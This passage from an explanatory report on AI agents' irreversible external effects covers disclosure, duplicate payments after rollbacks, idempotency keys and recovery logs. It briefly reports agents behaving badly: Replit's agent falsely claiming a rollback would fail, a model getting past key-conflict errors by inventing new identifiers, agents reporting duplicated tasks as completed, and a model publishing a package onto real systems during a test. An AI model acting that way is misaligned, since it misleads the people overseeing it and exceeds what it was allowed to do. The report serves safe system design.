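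Some recipients can accept an output provisionally. In the patent's example, a database starts work on a request but waits for a final signal before making the result permanent. For an agent, an email draft or a scheduled post serves the same purpose. *Cordon* (2026) applies transactions to agents' tool calls. Before an external effect becomes final, it requires a check that the effect is still waiting for release, that the agent has authority for it and that it follows from valid information. The shop's emails might have passed this check, because the owner had asked for the codes to be sent and the list of codes was a genuine result from the database.

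*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent frameworks that let users go back to an earlier point have the same problem. It cites Google's Agent Development Kit documentation, which warns that rewinding cannot undo external effects.

### Cancel, offset or neither

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished ordinary database operations, which a system can undo, from "real" actions, which it cannot. His examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. A compensating action may still help. For example, a firm that has underpaid somebody can pay the difference.

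What the owner can do usually depends on how far the effect has got:

| External effect | When the owner can cancel it | What can offset it later | What nothing restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | While it is still in the outbox | A correction | The time before the recipient read it |
| Secret or personal data | Before anyone outside has access | A new key, if the secret was a key | Secrecy |
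| Payment | Before the payment is complete | A refund or a payment back | Money that the recipient won't or can't return |
| Package or post | Before publication | Removal and a corrected version | What readers learned and what installed copies did |
| Request to another firm's software | Before the firm's software acts on it | A cancellation with a fee, or a return | Work already done, or a seat that somebody else has taken |
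| Physical action | Before the machine starts | A repair or replacement | A destroyed object that had no equal |
| Decision based on false information | Before the person acts | Compensation | Lost time and missed opportunities |

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls it compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls it irreversible because the agent's software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also treats intentional delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

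Both views fit part of the shop's case. A correction can fix the customers' false belief about their codes, but it could not undo the disclosure if an email had revealed someone's address.

The test for irreversibility in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* is stricter than most owners need. It classifies deleting a file from an outside service as irreversible, although soft deletion may let an administrator restore the file.

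Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody has saved the earlier state in full.
- The agent's account, or whoever else is acting, can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Backups and suitable permissions can meet the conditions about saving and writing back. No backup, however complete, can meet the condition about outsiders.

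### How many tools have irreversible effects

Waghmare and Sufi used these ideas to label 536 tools on 20 servers that connect agents to services. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible, 39 hard to recover from, 18 compensable and 31 restorable.

The researchers drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept the draft label, 67 got a stricter one and 6 a milder one. The 57% is therefore a rough figure. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. The 57% is a share of the available tools, whereas Anthropic counted each use of a tool, and an agent may edit a hundred files for every message it sends.

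Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference in one of their results. They define a task's reversibility ratio as

*ρ* = (tools that change nothing or whose effects the agent can exactly undo) / (all available tools).

They conclude that, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*) · *n* actions in a run of *n* cause unavoidable losses if the user changes the instructions. For an agent with five tools, one of which sends email, *ρ* is 0.8, so a run of 100 actions would include at least 20 of them. This would be right only if the agent used all its tools about equally often. Also, an email that still fits the new instructions causes no loss.

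Their main argument does not depend on the formula. A better model cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment, because the agent has already acted. They suggest tools with a built-in way to cancel, and plans that leave irreversible steps until late. In the shop, the emails did come last, but there was no pause beforehand for the owner to check the result.

Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when the user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that the agent cannot exactly undo. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what followed and continues. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as starting over, and the agent discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, so no real person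 had read a message or acted on it.

### Payments

A refund is a new payment in the opposite direction. The shop can usually refund a customer's card payment without the customer's help, though it may not get its processing fee back. If the agent sends a bank transfer to the wrong account, the owner generally has to ask her bank for help and may need the recipient's cooperation. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* classes a transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, as irreversible. The recipient can still send the money back, but the agent's software cannot force this.

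Even a full refund may not make up for all the harm caused by a wrong charge. If an agent charges a customer $600 instead of $60, the customer may miss a rent payment before the $540 comes back. The agent's owner would have to pay for any late fee separately.

### Published packages and posts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a software package during a misconfigured test and that the package ran on 15 real systems (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

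Removing a package from a public registry stops new downloads from that registry, but it does not delete copies already installed or undo anything they did. The owner of each affected computer has to learn of the problem and repair the damage. If the package contains only an ordinary mistake, its publisher can release a corrected version, but users who don't update will keep the faulty one.

A deleted post leaves similar traces. Readers may have saved or forwarded it, and a correction rarely reaches exactly the same people. The shop knows who its 40 customers are and can write to each of them, but it could not contact everyone who had read a false announcement on a public page.

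### Other firms' systems and people's decisions

One request can start a chain of automated actions. Suppose the agent orders 2,000 mugs instead of 200. The supplier's software may reserve the stock, book a lorry and order more packaging before anyone at either firm notices the mistake. A quick cancellation might stop all of this, but if the shop cancels an hour later, the supplier may have to cancel the lorry and the packaging separately, and may charge the shop for both.

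The shop also cannot see the whole chain. Gray described an early proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would record which transactions had used each value, so that a correction could reach all of those transactions. The amount of bookkeeping discouraged most people, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency information grew exponentially. For the mug order, the records would also have to cover several firms, each with its own database.

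The owner can at least keep a record of what her own agent started. The log entry for the mugs should include the supplier's order number, because she would need it to cancel the order.

People also act on what a system shows them. At PocketOS, restoring the database could not make up for the Saturday morning when customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

An agent can cause such losses without changing any data. If Jason Lemkin had believed the claim by Replit's agent that a rollback wouldn't work, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could have restored.

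### Why disclosure is the hardest case

Suppose the agent had put all 40 addresses in the "To" line of one email. Each customer would have received the addresses of 39 others. The owner could delete the email from her account and restore every file in the shop, but 40 copies would remain in mailboxes she cannot open. She could ask the customers to delete them, but she couldn't check whether they had, and a customer who did might still remember a neighbour's name.

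Once an agent has disclosed information, nobody can make the people who saw it forget it. Deleting the original only stops more people from finding it there, and anyone who already has a copy can still pass it on. Most other external effects can be at least approximately reversed. For example, a recipient can send money back, and cancelling a booking frees the seat.

A leaked key is a partial exception, because it is useful only while a service accepts it. The owner can replace it in four steps:

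1. She creates a new key.
2. She gives it to the programs that need it.
3. She disables the old key and checks that the service now rejects it.
4. She searches the service's log for anything that somebody did with the old key after the leak, including creating further keys.

If the old key gives access to something valuable, she should disable it first, even though the shop may stop working for a few minutes. Replacing the key makes the leaked copy useless but does not reverse earlier misuse. If somebody has already used it to download the customer list, that list remains disclosed. Customers cannot replace their dates of birth or medical histories as she can replace a key.

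Deleting the file that contained the key does not disable the key. If the file was in a Git repository, earlier commits still contain the key. Shadow repositories, snapshots and backups may hold more copies. Restoring one of them after the key has been replaced could put the disabled key back into the shop's settings, and the programs that use it would stop working.

An agent can disclose data through an action that seems only to read something. To open a web page, it sends the page's address to the website, and that address can contain information from the agent's context. A rule that requires approval only for changes would not cover such a request.

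Waghmare and Sufi compared approval rules on recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, they could link the attacker's goal to a particular action. A rule that required approval before every change would have paused the agent at that action in 18 of those runs. A stricter rule also required approval before an agent that had read data could contact an address outside an approved list. It would have paused the agent in all 29 runs. The 11 additional cases all depended on treating web requests as possible disclosures.

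The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. The comparison used existing records, so it did not test whether a person would have noticed the danger and refused. It also covered only attacks whose harmful action the researchers could identify.

### What the 40 customers still have

The shop's owner has now restored the file of codes, the campaign folder and the database rows, and put the previous release back on the server. She has kept the orders that came in after the mistake. The customers are still affected in several ways:

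- **All 40 have the email.** She cannot reliably tell who has read it. A second email can correct the mistake, and it should repeat each customer's code, because some people will have thrown theirs away.
- **Some paid too much.** A customer who should have had 10% off a $60 order is owed $6. The owner can find these orders by comparing purchases made while the codes were missing with the list of 40 customers.
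- **They have lost time.** If the codes were missing for three days, restoring the old expiry date leaves everyone with three days fewer. She can offset this by extending the codes into January.
- **Some may have bought a present elsewhere.** A larger discount might bring them back for another purchase, but they no longer need this one.
- **Some may trust the shop less.** They may also have told friends about the email or posted a complaint, and the correction may never reach the people who heard about it.

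Before sending the second email, the owner should test several of the restored codes at the checkout, because she cannot recall that email either. She should also keep the email provider's record of the first email, because if she has restored the agent's context too, the agent no longer has a record of sending it and could send it again.

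## What goes wrong when an agent resumes from an earlier state?

An email is a fairly cheap action to repeat after a rollback. A payment is not. Suppose the shop's owner approves a $600 invoice from the mug supplier:

1. At 14:00 the harness saves a checkpoint that lists the invoice as approved and unpaid.
2. At 14:01 the agent asks the payment service to send the money, and the service sends it.
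3. The harness crashes before it saves the service's reply.
4. At 14:05 the harness restarts from the 14:00 checkpoint.
5. The agent sees an approved, unpaid invoice and pays it.

The supplier now has $1,200. The checkpoint was accurate when the harness saved it, and the payment service carried out two valid requests. The mistake happened because the agent's state was from 14:00 and the bank account's was from 14:05. This is another case of the output commit problem.

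### How a payment service recognises a repeated request

Many payment services can recognise a repeated request if the sender attaches an idempotency key, an identifier for one particular request. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without sending the money again.

The service has to save the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two saves would cause the same problem on its side. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that writes both in one database transaction. If two copies of a request arrive at once, the second waits for the first to finish. It gets the first one's receipt if the first succeeds, and can go ahead if the first fails.

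All this depends on the second request having the same key as the first. A programmer can easily make an ordinary program reuse its key, but a restored language model may generate a new one. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. They placed the checkpoint just before a transfer. The bank paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

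The comparison is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but it covers only one model and simulated services. The true rate is also uncertain after only ten runs, since a rate of 75% would give ten out of ten in about one experiment in 18. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites another experiment in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Even if the model is set to always choose its most likely output, it may not produce the same key, because small rounding differences in the processors can change the text. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of problems with external effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a work automation tool.

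### Five ways in which a restored state can be wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five failures that can follow a rollback even when the checkpoint itself is undamaged.

**A checkpoint can leave out state the agent needs.** For example, an agent checks a new price list and notes in its conversation that the prices are correct. The checkpoint includes the conversation but not the temporary folder that holds the list. After a crash, the sandbox recreates the folder from an old template that contains last year's list. The agent relies on its earlier note and publishes last year's prices as checked.

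Even a checkpoint that covers everything can restore a mismatched state if its parts come from different moments. For example, an agent might repair the checkout and record in the conversation that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair, the agent may deploy the broken checkout without testing it again.

The outside world may have changed since the agent's state was saved. Suppose an agent keeps a list of employees who receive the monthly sales figures, and one of them leaves the firm. If the agent is then rolled back to a list saved before she left, it sends her the next month's figures.

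**The second run can differ from the first.** The agent checks 50 of the shop's 600 product pages at random and finds the only one with a wrong price, but crashes before recording it. After the restore, it draws a new random sample of 50 pages. This sample has about a 92% chance of missing the faulty page, in which case the agent reports that all is well.

The duplicate payment is an example of a **forgotten external effect**. Similarly, if the agent creates an access key for the photo storage and crashes before recording it, the restored agent creates another, and the first key stays active without anyone knowing about it. Rollback can also make a used one-time approval reappear in the agent's state, so the service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones.

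### How often the five failures occurred

To count these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. Of these tasks, 241 were command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 106 were AgentBench tasks involving operating system commands, databases and a simulated household. All the agents used the model DeepSeek-v4.

For each execution, the researchers chose one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own function and reran the relevant later steps. They did this three times when checking for a second run that differed from the first. AI agents worked out which steps depended on which data and tested for the five failures. A failure counted only if it involved something that could change the outcome of the task. The researchers then labelled every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were genuine.

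The table shows how many executions had each failure, out of 347 per system. One execution can appear in several columns.

| System | Missing state | Mismatched state | Changed outside world | Different second run | Forgotten external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
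| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All five | 1,166 (67%) | 489 (28%) | 198 (11%) | 1,174 (68%) | 40 (2%) |

E2B's machine snapshots had no missing or mismatched state, because they save the sandbox's files and memory at the same moment. But they don't include a conversation that the harness stores on another computer.

LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a single point in the work, which avoids mismatches, but they don't save the files. Hermes can restore files from any checkpoint, but it removes only the latest turn of the conversation, even if the checkpoint is older. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both, and restoring both is safer.

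Forgotten external effects were rare because few of the benchmark tasks had a lasting effect on an outside service. Most dealt with local files, databases or simulations. The 2% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent that pays invoices or sends emails would repeat a payment or an email after a restore.

Agents that go back to try again depend on the next attempt being different, so the 1,174 second runs that differed from the first are not all wrong results. The danger is that a check or approval from the first run carries over to a second run that it doesn't fit. The systems saved checkpoints at different times, so the table doesn't rank them by safety.

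### Why recording the payment first does not help

The duplicate payment might seem to come from recording too late. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows, with the agent recording the action after taking it in one version and before taking it in the other. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps and resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

| Action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
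|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If an agent pays an invoice before recording the payment and is interrupted between the two steps, it may pay again after being restored. If it records the payment first, the invoice may never be paid, because the restored agent finds it marked as paid and moves on. The failure rates are so high because every interruption in the tests came at the worst possible point, where a real crash would rarely happen.

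Neither paying first nor recording the payment first can work, because the restored agent has only the record to go by. If it pays first, a missing record can mean that it never paid, or that it paid and crashed before recording the payment. If it records first, an existing record can mean that it paid, or that it crashed just before paying. In both cases, the agent can't tell from the record whether it still needs to pay.

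Shortening the gap between the payment and the checkpoint makes a crash during it less likely, but some gap will always remain because the payment service and the checkpoint store are separate systems that save at different times. After a crash in that gap, the harness has to rely on the payment service to find out whether the payment went through. Either the service detects a repeated request, or the harness checks the status of the first one.

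### Fixing the key before the checkpoint

The harness can create the idempotency key and save it in the checkpoint before the agent is able to pay. The restored agent can then reuse that key instead of inventing a new one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that a second attempt must send the same key as the first, and warns that this offers no protection if the service ignores keys.

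The best evidence for stable keys comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of 25,930 test episodes with simulated services. Li tested lost replies, late requests and requests delivered twice rather than restores from checkpoints, but the agent faces a similar doubt about whether it has already acted. When every action that could cause a duplicate accepted a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

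Most of the remaining risk came from how agents used the keys. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries with a newly written key did, as did 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key.

A key saved at 14:00 doesn't help if the owner restores the agent to its state at 13:30, before the harness created the key. The harness could avoid this by building the key from something outside the agent, such as the supplier's invoice number. A key like `pay-invoice-7731` would be the same however far back the agent went.

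Many actions have no such number, so a program has to compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. This key would change if the restored model worded the payment note differently or if the second attempt fell into the next time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets a tool's developer choose which parts of a request go into the key, so the shop could include the supplier and the amount but leave out the note.

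Any key based on contents can also block a repeat that the owner wants, such as a second, identical order of mugs. Trofimov and Novikov measured this trade-off on recorded runs in which a block of agent-written code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then tried again. They estimate that about one in four of these recoveries did lasting harm, for example by ordering a product twice.

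In the 30 harmful recoveries examined, keys based on contents would have matched between 100 and 118 of the 132 harmful actions. The same keys would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. They would not have prevented any of the six recoveries in which the agent did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. The runs used simulated applications and mostly older models.

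According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details. That would stop a restored agent from paying $650 under the key for a $600 payment. The harness should then wait for the owner, because the model may look for a way around the error. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model met three such conflicts and got past each one by using a new identifier.

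Keys also expire. Stripe can delete them once they are 24 hours old, and then treats a request with the same key as new. The billing company Chargebee recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. If the owner resumes Friday's checkpoint on Monday and the agent resends Friday's payment request, either service may treat it as a new payment.

### Keeping a record that the rollback cannot erase

The shop can keep its own record for longer, as long as it is outside the recovery boundary. A log in the project folder would disappear in the same rollback as the agent's memory of the payment. With a log in separate storage, the harness would work like this:

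1. Before the agent pays, the harness writes the key, the supplier and the amount to the log, marked "started".
2. The harness sends the request with that key.
3. When the reply arrives, the harness adds the result and changes the mark to "finished".
4. After a restore, it looks up the key before allowing the payment. If there is no entry, the agent can pay. If the entry is "finished", it must not pay again. If the entry is only "started", the harness asks the payment service.

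The last case is the gap that occurred in Wu and colleagues' workflows. The log can't eliminate it, but it does show that the outcome is uncertain.

*Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which the developers stopped an agent after an outside service had saved an action but before the agent had recorded it. They ran each design six times. Without a log, the six runs produced 18 duplicate effects, because the agent repeated earlier steps too. With a log, they produced six, one for each interrupted action. With a log and a service that recognised repeated keys, they produced none.

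In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a fuller version that combines stable keys, a lasting log and a check with the service. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it caused no repeated effects, while each of three simpler designs caused them in 117. When Xu switched off the check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, the system could not tell whether the action had happened. An owner in that position would not know whether she had paid the supplier.

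The full system handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest design, though that would hardly matter to a shop that pays a few invoices a day. A more serious drawback is that the system cannot mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Xu built all the designs and the target service, and the trials reused 24 constructed cases, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

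### Rechecking what is true outside

Li proves that asking the payment service about the invoice does not make keys unnecessary if an earlier request can still be on its way. Suppose the first payment request gets stuck in a queue at 14:01. The restored agent asks at 14:05, finds no payment and pays. At 14:06 the first request goes through as well. However careful the model is, it cannot tell at 14:05 whether the first request is delayed or lost.

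In Li's experiments, six leading models almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost (0.5% of episodes), because they checked before retrying. When the request was late, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes.

Waiting before the check works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a rule to wait two minutes, the action ran exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. When the harness attached keys automatically, the action ran exactly once in 94% of episodes without the wait.

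Checks are more useful for facts that don't depend on a request in transit. After a restore, the harness can fetch the current staff list, stock and prices before the agent uses them. But it is hard to know which facts a saved state relies on. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their agents' records whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A note that a code is "valid now" may be false after a rollback, whereas "valid until 31 December 2026" means the same thing whenever the agent reads it.

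### Returning the recorded result

If the log already contains the result of a payment, the harness can give that result to the restored agent as though the payment had just gone through. The agent then continues with the real receipt number, without a second payment being made.

Zheng and colleagues propose a tool called ACRFence that would do this even when the model writes its request differently the second time. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers, and looking at those that express a purpose, such as the amount and the recipient:

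- If the purpose is the same, the agent gets the recorded result.
- If the purpose is different, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the earlier one. The action can go ahead only as part of an explicitly new branch of the work.

The second rule is needed because people often roll back to do something different. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, it shouldn't receive the old receipt when it tries to pay the right one. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the proposal. They acknowledge that the model that compares requests could misjudge one, and its accuracy is untested.

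Some frameworks already return saved results, but not in every situation. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed programs instead of a language model, so any repeated work came from the framework. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a pause for human approval, but it did after a crash, even though it had saved a record of that work. CrewAI repeated completed steps after a restore, including their external effects, contrary to its documentation. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are explicitly told to make early steps safe to repeat.

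Khan also found that actions can be duplicated without any rollback. When several copies of a program resumed the same paused LangGraph task at once, each usually carried out the approved action, so ten copies could make ten payments. When each copy had to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, only one went ahead and the others stopped.

Before relying on a framework for payments, the shop's developer could repeat the basic test with a payment service's test account. The developer would approve a payment, kill the program just after the service accepts it, restart the program, and count the payments. The count should come from the service rather than the agent, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.
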